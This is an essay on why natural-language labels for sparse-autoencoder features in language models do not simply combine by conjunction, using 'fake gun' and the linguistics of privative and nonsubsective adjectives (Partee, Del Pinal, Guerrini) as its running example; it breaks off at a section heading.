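# When natural language labels for a model's internal features fail to compose

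## What is a labelled feature, and what would it mean for two labels to compose?

A labelled feature is a direction in a language model's internal state, together with a short phrase in ordinary language that describes when the direction is active. A typical label is "references to firearms or guns". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have labelled very large numbers of features. They use the labels to work out what a model is processing, to look for signs of deception or dangerous knowledge, and to change how a model behaves.

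Many features are active at once, so people who read the labels tend to combine them. If one active feature has a label about firearms and another has a label about fakery, readers naturally conclude that the model represents something that is both a firearm and fake. This inference is sound for some pairs of labels and false for others, and readers can't tell which from the wording of the labels.

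### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Each position in the list is a unit, and a single unit seldom has a clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own combination of units. The directions overlap somewhat, but the overlap is manageable because only a few properties matter at any one token.

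A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at a token and computes a number for each feature $i$ in a large dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $c_i$ come from training. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions:

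$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. Training looks for the weights that make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second grows with total feature activity and pushes most features to zero at most tokens. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

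Suppose that only features A and B are active at some token, with activations 3 and 1.5. The reconstruction is then $\mathbf{b} + 3\,\mathbf{d}_A + 1.5\,\mathbf{d}_B$. The SAE supplies only this sum of vectors, which contains no words. Joining the two labels with "and", as a reader might later do, is a different operation that the equation does not justify.

Real cases involve many more features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the features, and therefore their labels, don't cover the rest. A set of 300 active features contains 44,850 pairs, too many to inspect by hand, so it matters a great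 deal whether people can work out what the features mean together from their labels alone.

### How a feature gets its label

The usual labelling method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to describe single neurons in GPT-2. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where a feature is active and how strongly. They then show a second language model some excerpts, often those with the highest activations, and ask it for a short phrase that captures the pattern. In the original format, the second model receives a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation. EleutherAI instead marks the most active tokens inside the running text. Bricken and colleagues sampled excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) works from the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$.

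Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, has an entry for a feature in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. It is feature 9928 in a dictionary of 32,768, trained on the activations of layer 4. The model gpt-4o-mini labelled it "references to firearms and gun-related terminology". The entry also lists the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes as the next token, starting with "firearms", "firearm", "gun" and "rifle". These tokens match the label, which is a useful cross-check because the label came from texts in which the feature is active, while the list comes from the direction itself.

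The same page lists the feature as active on 1.72% of tokens, or about one in 58, in a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Guns are surely not the subject of that much writing, so the label doesn't seem to fit all of these activations. Many are probably weak and occur on text that has little to do with firearms. Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern in their features, whose descriptions fitted strong activations better than weak ones. "Feature A is active" can therefore be a much weaker statement than its label suggests, and "A and B are both active" can be weaker still.

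A feature's label also depends on which model writes it. Neuronpedia lists two labels for another feature in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. gpt-3.5-turbo wrote "the word 'Gun' or variants of it", and gpt-4o-mini wrote "references to firearms or guns". The favoured next tokens support the first label. They include "nery", "ners", "smith" and "ship", which complete words that begin with "gun", and "nar", which completes the man's name Gunnar. A reader who sees only the second label will think the feature is about weapons, when it is at least partly about a string of letters. Labels can differ even more. On Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, which collects recent output of OpenAI's method, three models label the same feature of Gemma-2B. One labels it as discussions of economic agreements, another as names of places, and the third as "specific locations or proper nouns". The excerpt beside all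 three labels contains the journal title *Science of the Total Environment*.

### Steering

A label written in this way describes the inputs that make a feature active. OpenAI pointed out that its explanations covered behaviour "as a function of the original text input" and left downstream effects aside. To learn about effects, researchers intervene. The commonest intervention is steering, in which they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

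$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_A$$

The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide presents this steering method as the default and describes a negative strength as removing the feature. But a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount of the direction whether or not the feature was active, so it can subtract more than was present. Steering with two features adds two terms, $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_A + \beta\,\mathbf{d}_B$.

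Clamping is a closely related method in which the experimenter sets $f_A$ to a chosen value and rebuilds the activations with it. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The effect matched the label, at least in subject matter, but a match is not guaranteed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, treating each explanation as a claim that the neuron carries the concept's causal influence. Even the most confident explanations had little or no causal efficacy. Neurons are usually messier than SAE features, but knowing when a feature is active also doesn't establish what it does.

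### The conjunctive reading

If two features A and B have labels *a* and *b*, the conjunctive reading is the inference from "A and B are both active" to "what is represented is both *a* and *b*". The inference is easy to make, partly because of how people define their terms. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, the values of an interpretable feature correspond to "the presence or absence of a single concept", where a natural language description picks out the concept. If A's activity means that *a* is present, and B's activity means that *b* is present, then both are present. This argument is logically valid, but the word "present" is a problem.

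In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) gives the name "feature composition view" to a related but more ambitious idea, that word meanings in a language model consist of features. On this view, "king" might consist of *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head-of-family*, each to some degree. One argument for the view is that an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod responds by supposing that every English word is printed on a sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten vertical strips. Some strips would recur, and you could rebuild many words by recombining them, but the strips would reveal nothing about what the words mean. Features could likewise rebuild an activation without being parts of a word's meaning. SAE features, unlike the strips, mostly seem interpretable,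 which favours the view, but this support depends on the labels.

The conjunctive reading works for "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) use this example in *Beyond a Bag of Features* to illustrate what one would expect of features that compose, since being yellow doesn't make a shovel any less of a shovel. If a feature labelled "yellow" and another labelled "shovel" are both active on the phrase, a reader can correctly conclude that it describes something that is both yellow and a shovel, because "yellow shovel" applies to exactly the things that are both.

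The GPT-2 dictionary that contains the "Gun" feature also contains one that Neuronpedia lists as "terms associated with inauthenticity or deception", whose direction favours "faux", "false" and "phony". Suppose both are active on the sentence "The robber was carrying a fake gun." Joining the labels with "and" suggests a thing that is both inauthentic and a firearm, but the robber may have had a piece of moulded plastic. "Fake" does not add a property to a gun in the way that "yellow" adds one to a shovel, and a reader who reports that the sentence describes a robber with a real gun is mistaken.

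Grindrod gives a similar example while explaining the feature composition view. He suggests that in "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the representation of "lion" might lose features like *ferocious*, *dangerous* and *large* and gain *cuddly* and *soft*. Whether models do this reliably is an empirical question. If they did, the danger would be smaller, because the misleading features would be inactive by the time anyone read the list.

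### A text about guns, and a gun

The "fake gun" error occurs when a reader drops "references to" from the GPT-2 dictionary's label "references to firearms or guns" and takes the label to describe a gun rather than text that mentions guns. The robbery sentence does refer to guns, and it also contains a term associated with inauthenticity, so both labels, and their conjunction, are true of it.

A label can be read in two ways. On the topic reading, it means only that the text mentions or concerns something. On the predicate reading, it means that the thing described really has the named property. The difference hardly matters for "yellow shovel", because the conjunction of "yellow" and "shovel" is true on both readings. For "fake gun", the conjunction is true on the topic reading but false on the predicate reading, which implies that the robber is holding a real gun.

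Most labels in use name topics. Grindrod gives a random sample of 25 labels from Gemma-2-2b, five from each of five layers. Eight begin with "references to", four begin with "terms related to", and most of the rest also name kinds of text, such as "legal case information and citations". The labelling method makes this likely, because a labelling model receives excerpts and has to find what they have in common, which is usually a subject or a turn of phrase. A prefix such as "references to" is therefore accurate, but it is tedious, and people shorten the label to something like "the firearms feature".

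Grindrod also looks at the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of growing grim about the mouth. Grindrod picked this example because it has so few active features. Only four contribute noticeably in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and their short labels cover forms of "grow", words that end in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. Even in this simple case, the labels joined with "and" describe the word and its surroundings fairly well, but they don't describe the narrator.

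A single label can raise the problem by itself. Neuronpedia labels a Gemma-2-2B feature "references to counterfeit and luxury fashion items", and the feature's direction promotes "Gucci", "Vuitton", "replica" and "bootleg". The label describes a topic well, since people who write about fake handbags also write about the brands. But it is wrong if read as two properties of one handbag, because a counterfeit Gucci bag is not a Gucci bag.

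Some labels can support more than the topic reading. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on actual errors in code. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. These tests give some support to the predicate reading, "this code contains an error". The same researchers also report features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. A reader cannot tell from the activity of such a feature alone whether the code is unsafe or merely concerns safety. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning when they distinguish "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

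The topic reading fails if the label is wrong, as it may be for the feature that favours "Gunnar". It also doesn't specify which property belongs to which thing. For example, "A yellow bucket stood beside the shovel" is about yellow things and about shovels, but it doesn't mention a yellow shovel.

### Three claims that two labels compose

Researchers who say that features compose may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

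The claim closest to the conjunctive reading is that wherever A and B are both active, the text is about *a* and *b* or, on the predicate reading, describes something that is both. We can test this by reading passages in which both features are active. Good separate labels for A and B are not enough to establish it, because whoever wrote each label may never have seen a passage in which the other feature was active.

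A different claim concerns the set of active features. Write $S(p)$ for the features active on a phrase $p$. If features compose in this sense, then

$$S(\text{yellow shovel}) \approx S(\text{yellow}) \cup S(\text{shovel})$$

so that adding an adjective brings in new features and leaves the noun's features alone. No label appears in the formula. The test is to run the SAE on the phrase and on its parts and compare the lists. Bolik and colleagues did much the same with nouns and compatible adjectives, and typically between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun were no longer active on it once adjectives came before it. A yellow shovel is a shovel all the same. The claim about the text can therefore be true of a phrase for which the claim about the set is false. The reverse can happen too: if both features stay active on "fake gun", the set is just as the formula predicts, and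 there is still no gun.

The remaining claim is that steering with both features, by adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_A + \beta\,\mathbf{d}_B$ to the activations, should produce output that shows the effects suggested by both labels. Although the experimenter adds the two directions exactly, their effects may not add, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and can respond to both directions together differently from the sum of their responses to each. Finding out requires steering with each feature alone and then with both, and comparing the outputs.

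Such a test also requires deciding beforehand what would count as success. For example, steering a model with the "gun" and "inauthenticity" features might produce a story about a detective with a real revolver and a forged passport. The story includes both topics, but if the aim was a story about a fake gun, the steering failed.

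## Why is a fake gun not simply a gun that is also fake?

To judge whether a steered model has written about a fake gun, we need to know what "fake gun" means. Linguists have studied such phrases since about 1970, many of them in terms of extensions. The extension of "gun" is the set of all guns, the extension of "fake gun" is the set of all fake guns, and a theory of "fake" has to explain how speakers get from one set to the other.

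If "fake" worked like "yellow", "fake gun" would apply to anything in both the set of fake things and the set of guns. Every fake gun would then be a gun, however we defined the set of fake things. Most English speakers would deny that a fake gun is a gun.

### Four classes of modifier

The linguist Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, sets out the usual classification of adjectives, then argues that part of it is wrong. The classification sorts adjectives by how the extension of the whole phrase relates to that of the noun. Below, $A$ is the adjective, $N$ is the noun and $\mathrm{Ext}$ means "the extension of".

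| Class | Example | Condition, for every noun $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | carnivorous mammal | $\mathrm{Ext}(A\,N) = \mathrm{Ext}(A) \cap \mathrm{Ext}(N)$ |
| Subsective | skillful surgeon | $\mathrm{Ext}(A\,N) \subseteq \mathrm{Ext}(N)$ |
| Privative | counterfeit money | $\mathrm{Ext}(A\,N) \cap \mathrm{Ext}(N) = \varnothing$ |
| Plain nonsubsective | alleged thief | none |

"Blond", "rectangular" and "French" are also intersective. "Typical", "recent" and "good" are subsective but not intersective. The traditional list of privatives includes "fictitious", "imaginary" and the prefix "ex-", and the plain nonsubsective adjectives include "potential", "likely" and "disputed".

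These definitions are demanding because they must hold for every noun. *Adjectives and semantic composition* (Potts) defines an adjective as nonsubsective if, for even one noun, the adjective-noun phrase applies to something outside the noun's extension. A single alleged thief who is innocent therefore makes "alleged" nonsubsective. Similarly, "counterfeit" is not privative if even one counterfeit thing still counts as what the noun names. There could well be such a case, because whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf depends on the noun as well as the adjective, as *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) points out.

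Partee also gives each class a meaning postulate, which is an axiom that records what follows from a word's meaning. Write $A(N)(x)$ for "$x$ is an $A$ $N$", so that skillful(surgeon)(Francis) means that Francis is a skillful surgeon. The box $\Box$ means "necessarily". Slightly simplified, the postulates are:

$$\text{Intersective:}\quad \exists P\;\Box\,\forall N\,\forall x\,[A(N)(x) \leftrightarrow P(x) \wedge N(x)]$$

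$$\text{Subsective:}\quad \Box\,\forall N\,\forall x\,[A(N)(x) \rightarrow N(x)]$$

$$\text{Privative:}\quad \Box\,\forall N\,\forall x\,[A(N)(x) \rightarrow \neg N(x)]$$

Plain nonsubsective adjectives have no postulate, because nothing follows about whether the noun applies. An alleged thief may or may not be a thief.

In the intersective postulate, $\exists P$ comes before $\forall N$, so the property $P$ must be the same for every noun. For example, "carnivorous" adds the same property to "mammal" as to "plant". The conjunctive reading treats each feature label as a fixed $P$ of this kind, which contributes the same property whatever other features are active.

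The usual test for intersective adjectives is an inference. If Francis is a skillful surgeon and also a violinist, it doesn't follow that Francis is a skillful violinist, since the skill may be limited to surgery. If "skillful" is replaced by "French", the inference is valid. The postulates explain the difference. From "Francis is a French surgeon", the intersective postulate yields $P(\text{Francis})$, meaning that Francis is French, which combines with "Francis is a violinist" to give "Francis is a French violinist". From "Francis is a skillful surgeon", the subsective postulate yields only that Francis is a surgeon.

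This failure arises because "skillful" without a noun doesn't name a property that Francis would keep from one occupation to another. Binding, the question of which property belongs to which thing, isn't the problem, since the skill, the surgery and the violin all belong to Francis.

The class can also vary between readings of the same word. Morzycki's *The Lexical Semantics of Adjectives* (2013) discusses "Olga is a beautiful dancer", which can mean that Olga is beautiful and a dancer, or that she dances beautifully. Only the first reading is a conjunction. On the second reading, someone can say "That beautiful dancer isn't beautiful" without contradiction.

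### Why "tall" only seems to fail the test

"Tall" also seems to fail the test. In Partee's example, Tom is a tall 14-year-old and a basketball player, but he may not be a tall basketball player. Hans Kamp argued in 1975 that "tall" is still intersective, and that the inference looks invalid because the standard of height changes between the premise and the conclusion.

One way to check whether the noun sets the standard for an adjective is to keep both words the same and change the rest of the sentence. Partee compares "My two-year-old son built a really tall snowman yesterday" with a sentence in which linguistics students built the snowman. Readers expect the students' snowman to be much taller, though both are called a "really tall snowman", so the noun can't be setting the standard here.

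Morzycki shows what would go wrong if the standard never moved. Dumbo is a small elephant and Mickey is a big mouse. If there were one set of small things, everything smaller than a member of it would have to be in it too. Mickey is smaller than Dumbo, so Mickey would be small as well as big. By the same reasoning Dumbo would be big as well as small. The remedy is to give the adjective a comparison class $C$, which the context supplies:

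$$\text{big}(x, C) \wedge \text{elephant}(x)$$

This is an ordinary conjunction. "Big" seems to depend on the noun because $C$ is usually the set of things the noun names, but $C$ can be a different set. In an example Morzycki borrows from Christopher Kennedy, Kyle's car is an expensive BMW but not expensive for a BMW, because it is the cheapest model the company makes.

If $C$ stays fixed, the inference about Tom is valid, and he is a basketball player who is tall for a 14-year-old. The linguist Muffy Siegel noticed in the 1970s that English prepositions help separate the two kinds of adjective, since people are tall *for* a 14-year-old but skillful *as* a surgeon.

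The distinction between them is less sharp than this suggests. Francis is still a violinist who is skillful as a surgeon, and Morzycki allows that a hidden extra argument might also account for some of the truly subsective adjectives. In practice, bare labels such as "small size" and "skill" need the same care. Each can be part of a true conjunction once the reader fills in "for an elephant" or "as a surgeon", but neither label contains that information.

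### Adjectives as functions

A hidden comparison class cannot explain "alleged", because there is no set of alleged things from which to pick out the thieves, and "That thief is alleged" is not a normal English sentence. Richard Montague, Kamp and Terence Parsons concluded that such an adjective must be a function that takes the noun's meaning as input and returns the meaning of the whole phrase. Montague, who credited the idea to Kamp and Parsons, applied it to every adjective. In a passage that Partee quotes, he wrote that an adjective phrase denotes "always a function from properties to properties".

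A property, in this sense, is more than an extension, because it determines which things have it in every possible world, meaning every way things could have been. The difference matters even for "skillful". Suppose that, by coincidence, all surgeons were violinists and all violinists were surgeons. "Surgeon" and "violinist" would then have the same extension, so a function that took an extension as input would have to return the same result for both. But the skillful surgeons might not be the skillful violinists. The two properties differ because in some possible worlds some surgeons don't play the violin.

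"Alleged" makes direct use of other possible worlds. Morzycki gives it roughly the following meaning, where $w$ is the world in which someone uses the phrase and $\text{Alleg}(w)$ is the set of worlds that fit what people allege in $w$:

$$\text{alleged}(N)(x)(w) \;=\; \forall w' \in \text{Alleg}(w)\,[N(x)(w')]$$

So Olga is an alleged murderer if she is a murderer in every world that fits the allegations. The formula leaves open whether she is a murderer in the actual world, as it should. Morzycki notes that the formula simplifies what allegations are. Still, it shows how an adjective can use the full meaning of "murderer" without implying that the word applies to anyone.

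Why did Montague treat "carnivorous" as a function too, when a set would do? He wanted each grammatical category to have one type of meaning, so that a single rule could combine any adjective with any noun. Linguists call this strategy "generalizing to the worst case". It costs little, because a function can imitate a conjunction:

$$\text{Canadian}(N)(x) \;=\; \text{Canadian}(x) \wedge N(x)$$

No condition added to a noun can reproduce the meaning of "alleged". Many linguists now treat intersective adjectives as plain properties and other adjectives as functions. Siegel found some support for a mixed theory in Russian, where many adjectives have a short form and a long form. "The student is intelligent" reportedly means intelligent in general with the short form and intelligent as a student with the long form. Morzycki warns that many Russian speakers may not share this judgment.

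Treating adjectives as functions from properties to properties is too permissive. Such a function could turn "gun" into "teapot", and no language seems to have an adjective that arbitrary. Partee therefore looks for a more restrictive theory, in which all adjectives except a small group like "alleged" pick out some of the things the noun applies to. "Fake" is the obvious obstacle to this theory, because a fake gun does not seem to be a gun.

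### Partee: "fake" stretches the noun

Partee proposes that there are no privative adjectives. "Fake" is subsective, but it makes listeners stretch "gun" to cover both real and fake guns. Fake guns are then a subset of guns in the stretched sense.

One piece of evidence is that people ask and understand the question "Is that gun real or fake?" If "gun" covered only real guns, the answer would always be "real", and the word "real" would always be redundant. Likewise, "fur" has to cover both kinds in "I don't care whether that fur is fake or real". Partee can also explain why "A fake gun is not a gun" seems true. The word "fake" stretches the first "gun" to include fake guns, but nothing stretches the second. Without a word like "fake" or "real", people take "gun" to mean real guns, for example when they ask how many guns the law lets each person own.

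The other evidence comes from Polish, in which speakers can split a noun phrase, putting the adjective at one end of the sentence and the noun at the other. A Polish speaker can say, word for word, "To large we-entered valley", meaning that they entered a large valley. In an unpublished paper from 2000, Anita Nowak looked at which adjectives allow this. Intersective adjectives do, and so do subsective ones such as "skillful" and "typical", but "alleged", "potential" and "disputed" don't. The privatives "counterfeit", "imaginary" and "fictitious" also allow it, which is odd because the traditional classification puts privatives even further from "skillful" than "alleged" is. If privatives are really subsective, then the adjectives that allow splitting are just the subsective ones.

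The Polish evidence has some complications. "Former" is traditionally considered privative, but its Polish counterpart doesn't split, whereas the counterpart of "past" does, and Partee leaves that as a puzzle. A Polish colleague also told her that the judgments are less clear-cut than her examples suggest. Still, the contrast between "counterfeit" and "alleged" is hard to explain if both are simply non-subsective.

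Partee explains the stretching with two principles she had developed with Kamp. According to the Non-Vacuity Principle, listeners interpret a predicate, if they can, so that it applies to some things and not to others. According to the Head Primacy Principle, they interpret the noun first and then adjust the adjective to it. The principles often work together. For example, knives in general are sharp, but "a sharp knife" is still informative because listeners keep the ordinary meaning of "knife" and raise the standard for "sharp" until only some knives meet it.

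The principles conflict in "stone lion". If "lion" keeps its ordinary meaning, the phrase applies to nothing, since no lion is made of stone. Partee holds that Non-Vacuity takes precedence, so listeners give up Head Primacy and let "lion" cover statues of lions. Likewise, no ordinary gun is fake, so listeners widen "gun" to include fake ones.

The conjunctive reading works only if "gun" is stretched to include fake guns, and a reader would know to stretch it only if they already knew that "fake" applied to it. A reader who finds "firearms" in a list of labels will give the word its ordinary meaning.

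"Fake" also fails the Francis test, even when "gun" is stretched to include fake guns. A cigarette lighter shaped like a pistol is a fake gun and a lighter, but it is not a fake lighter. So "fake" is at best subsective, like "skillful", and there is no single property of fakeness that an object keeps under every description.

Partee's account gives the right result for "fake watch". The phrase often refers to a working copy of a Rolex, which is a watch in the ordinary sense, so listeners needn't stretch "watch" for the phrase to apply to something. But Partee gives no definition of "fake" that would explain why some ordinary watches are fakes and no ordinary guns are. The gap is more serious for "fake fake gun". No fake gun is a fake example of a fake gun, so listeners have to stretch "fake gun" to cover more objects. Guerrini objects in *Keeping fake simple* that nothing in the account determines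 what these objects are. They might all be real guns, all be something else, or be a mixture.

Del Pinal, in *Meaning, Modulation, and Context*, argues that such stretching would also allow meanings that don't occur. Suppose a news report says that terrorists have constructed fake guns and plan to use them to attack a Halloween party. If "gun" could stretch to include toy guns, "fake guns" could mean fake toy guns, that is, real weapons disguised as toys. People don't understand the report that way, even though it would then make good sense. Guerrini reports another of Del Pinal's arguments, about the word "literally". If scientists have made "literally, stone lions", they have made living animals out of stone, so "literally" blocks the stretching. But a shop owner who sells "literally, fake guns" is still selling imitations, so "fake" doesn't seem to depend on stretching the way "stone"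 does.

### Del Pinal: two parts of a noun's meaning

Del Pinal instead divides a noun's meaning into two parts. The E-structure determines the noun's extension, and the C-structure contains general beliefs about the things in that extension. For "gun", these beliefs concern what parts guns have, what they look like, what they are for (shooting), and how they come into being (someone makes them for shooting). A thing can belong to a noun's extension without fitting the beliefs in its C-structure. For example, "Pete is a lion" can be true even if Pete doesn't look or behave like a lion.

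Adjectives can draw on both parts. In the entry that Guerrini attributes to Del Pinal, a fake gun has to meet three conditions:

- It is not a gun.
- Nobody made it for shooting.
- Someone made it to look like a gun.

This fits "fake gun" well, and it also explains which features of guns a fake gun shares, which Partee's account leaves open. A fake gun looks like a gun but doesn't function as one. Similar entries can distinguish "fake" from related adjectives. Roughly, a counterfeit $N$ is a non-$N$ that someone intends to look and work like an $N$, while an artificial $N$ is a non-$N$ that does work like one.

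As it stands, the entry treats a copied Rolex as a fake watch, which wrongly implies that even a good copy is not a watch and that nobody made it to tell the time. The entry would need a way to let "fake" apply to "Rolex" instead of "watch".

Del Pinal's system produces a contradiction for "fake fake gun", as Guerrini explains, crediting the observation to the linguist Joshua Martin. In this system, a fake gun is something that someone made to look like a gun. Adding another "fake" means that nobody made the object to look like a gun, but also that someone made it to look like a fake gun. Since fake guns have the same look as guns in this system, the object would have to be both made to look like a gun and not made to look like one, so the phrase could never apply to anything.

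A reviewer suggested to Guerrini that the system could be repaired by having the entry for a gun's appearance measure similarity to a typical gun, and having "fake" measure similarity again each time it applies. Guerrini replies that similarity would then provide the explanation, and that a simpler theory can use it without dividing up the noun's meaning.

### Guerrini: resemblance and a real negation

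In Guerrini's theory, a fake $N$ is something that someone intends to resemble an $N$ and that is not an $N$. If $R(x, N)$ stands for "someone intends $x$ to resemble an $N$", then

$$\text{fake}(N)(x) \;=\; R(x, N) \wedge \neg N(x)$$

Something is a fake gun only if someone intended it to look like a gun. If some atoms on Mars happened to form the exact shape of a gun, nobody would call the result a fake gun.

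Guerrini argues that the phrase "fake watch" has two structures. In one, "fake" applies to "watch", and the phrase means something that imitates a watch but isn't one. In the other, "fake" first applies to an unspoken noun that the context supplies, such as "Rolex", and the result combines with "watch" by ordinary conjunction. The phrase then means a watch that is also a fake Rolex.

Italian word order partly separates two meanings of *fake* that English word order does not. *Un falso orologio*, with the adjective first, can only be an imitation that isn't a watch. *Un orologio falso* is most naturally a watch with a false brand. Six Italian speakers whom Guerrini consulted also accepted the second order for an object that wasn't a watch, in a story about a man who discovers in the desert that he can't tell the time.

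Guerrini uses Partee's principles to explain this last case. If the unspoken noun is "watch" itself, the phrase describes a watch that is not a watch, so listeners stretch the meaning of the spoken noun to avoid the contradiction. "That gun is fake" works in the same way. Guerrini's theory therefore still explains Partee's best evidence, but "fake" keeps its negation, and listeners stretch the noun only when a contradiction would otherwise arise.

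Guerrini names a result that would refute the theory. If Italian speakers judged that *un falso orologio* might be a watch, the theory would have to drop the negation. This answers a possible worry that an unspoken noun is flexible enough to explain away any counterexample.

The case for the theory rests largely on "fake fake gun". Applying the definition twice gives

$$\text{fake}(\text{fake}(\text{gun}))(x) \;=\; R(x, \text{fake gun}) \wedge \neg\,[R(x, \text{gun}) \wedge \neg\,\text{gun}(x)]$$

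which is equivalent to

$$R(x, \text{fake gun}) \wedge [\text{gun}(x) \vee \neg R(x, \text{gun})]$$

So a fake fake gun is something that someone intends to look like a fake gun, and that either is a gun or isn't meant to look like a gun. It can be a real gun. Someone who wants to commit a murder during a game with airsoft guns, which are realistic replicas, might build a gun that fires real bullets but passes for a replica. Terrorists might disguise a working gun as a toy to get it onto a plane. A cake in the shape of a well-known toy gun can also be a fake fake gun, although it is not a gun. "Fake" therefore differs from "non-", since a non-non-student is a student.

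These predictions seem right, but the evidence is thin. Guerrini put such cases to two English speakers without training in linguistics and to two linguists who judged the French equivalents. All four accepted them, although one of the English speakers found the doubled "fake" slightly odd. The cake is also a delicate case, because it fits the definition only if the baker can intend it to look like a toy gun without intending it to look like a gun. Even so, Guerrini's is the only one of the three accounts that gives a definite and plausible answer for all three test phrases.

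### How much depends on the faker?

Coulson and Fauconnier (1999), in *Fake Guns and Stone Lions*, doubt that any rule about the features of guns can define "fake gun". They ask readers to imagine an old, rusty gun that no longer fires. If a robber used it, people probably wouldn't call it a fake gun. But they probably would if someone bought the same gun at a garage sale to rob a shop without being able to hurt anyone. Only the plan differs between the two stories. Coulson and Fauconnier also mention Carlos Diaz, who went to prison for a robbery in which he used a zucchini hidden in his jacket as his weapon. They conclude that fakeness lies in the relation between what the faker intends and what the victim would believe.

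Guerrini's definition already includes an intention, so it can accommodate much of this. The zucchini was presumably meant to look like a gun under cloth. The rusty gun is harder, because it arguably still is a gun, and the definition classifies it as a fake only if "gun" means "working gun". Guerrini accepts that the full definition may need both resemblance and an intention to deceive. In one example, a prankster gives John an ordinary-looking radio and then broadcasts a false news report that all radios of that model are bombs. The prankster intends John to believe that the radio is a bomb, but nobody would call it a fake bomb, because it doesn't look or sound like one. An art student's copy of a famous painting, made to learn from it, resembles the original but isn't a fake, because the student doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

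### Compositional without being a conjunction

Partee, Del Pinal and Guerrini all treat "fake gun" as compositional, meaning that its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine, with some help from context. This would explain how people can understand a phrase like "fake reef" the first time they meet it. An idiom such as "red herring" is not compositional, since knowing what "red" and "herring" mean doesn't help people understand the phrase.

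Conjunction is just one way for parts to combine. Partee's postulate for "former" makes the difference easy to see:

$$\text{former}(N)(x) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{PAST}(N(x)) \wedge \neg N(x)$$

A former senator was a senator and is not one now. The "and" in this rule joins two conditions that both come from "senator", rather than joining "former" to "senator", and one of those conditions is that the person is not a senator. Guerrini's rule for "fake" has the same form. Someone who sees the labels "former" and "senator" and reports a person who is both has failed to apply "former" to the meaning of "senator".

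Readers can't avoid all such mistakes by keeping a list of words such as "fake", "former" and "alleged", because ordinary words can have the same effect with some nouns and not with others. The word "stone" has this effect on "lion", since a stone lion is not a lion, but not on "statue".

Even a complete dictionary of rules wouldn't be enough, because the rules have to apply in the right order. An alleged former spy is someone who people say used to be a spy, while a former alleged spy is someone people used to accuse of being one. With "and", neither order nor repetition makes a difference, so "fake and fake and a gun" means the same as "fake and a gun". A list of the labels "alleged", "former" and "spy" fits both people, so a reader who knew what each word meant still couldn't tell from the list which one the text describes.

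## Do people and language models treat these modifiers as the theory predicts?

The classification of adjectives predicts what people will infer. If "alleged" is plain nonsubsective, someone who reads about an alleged role should leave open whether there was a role. If "fake" is privative, people should conclude from "fake ID" that there is no ID, and from "ID" that it isn't fake.

Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016) tested these predictions on paid readers in *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*. They took 60 adjectives that linguists class as privative or plain nonsubsective and found ten news sentences for each, with a different noun every time. They made a copy of each sentence without the adjective. Five people judged how likely the copy was to follow from the original (deletion), and five judged how likely the original was to follow from the copy (insertion). The researchers used the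 majority answer. As a control, they used 100 random adjective-noun phrases, nearly all of which they expected to be subsective.

| Adjectives | Deletion, predicted | Deletion, found | Insertion, predicted | Insertion, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control sample | follows | follows in 96% | open | open in 73% |
| Plain nonsubsective | open | follows in 80% | open | mostly open |
| Privative | contradiction | often follows | contradiction | often contradiction |

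The plain nonsubsective adjectives behaved almost like ordinary ones, partly because of the sentences they appeared in. In one, Swiss officials had launched an investigation into Urs Tinner's alleged role, which is an investigation into a role whether or not Tinner played one. In another, there was a plan to deal with an expected surge in unemployment, which is a plan to deal with a surge even if the surge never comes. The role and the surge are only what the investigation and the plan are about, so deleting the adjective doesn't make either sentence false.

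### The asymmetry between "ID" and "fake ID"

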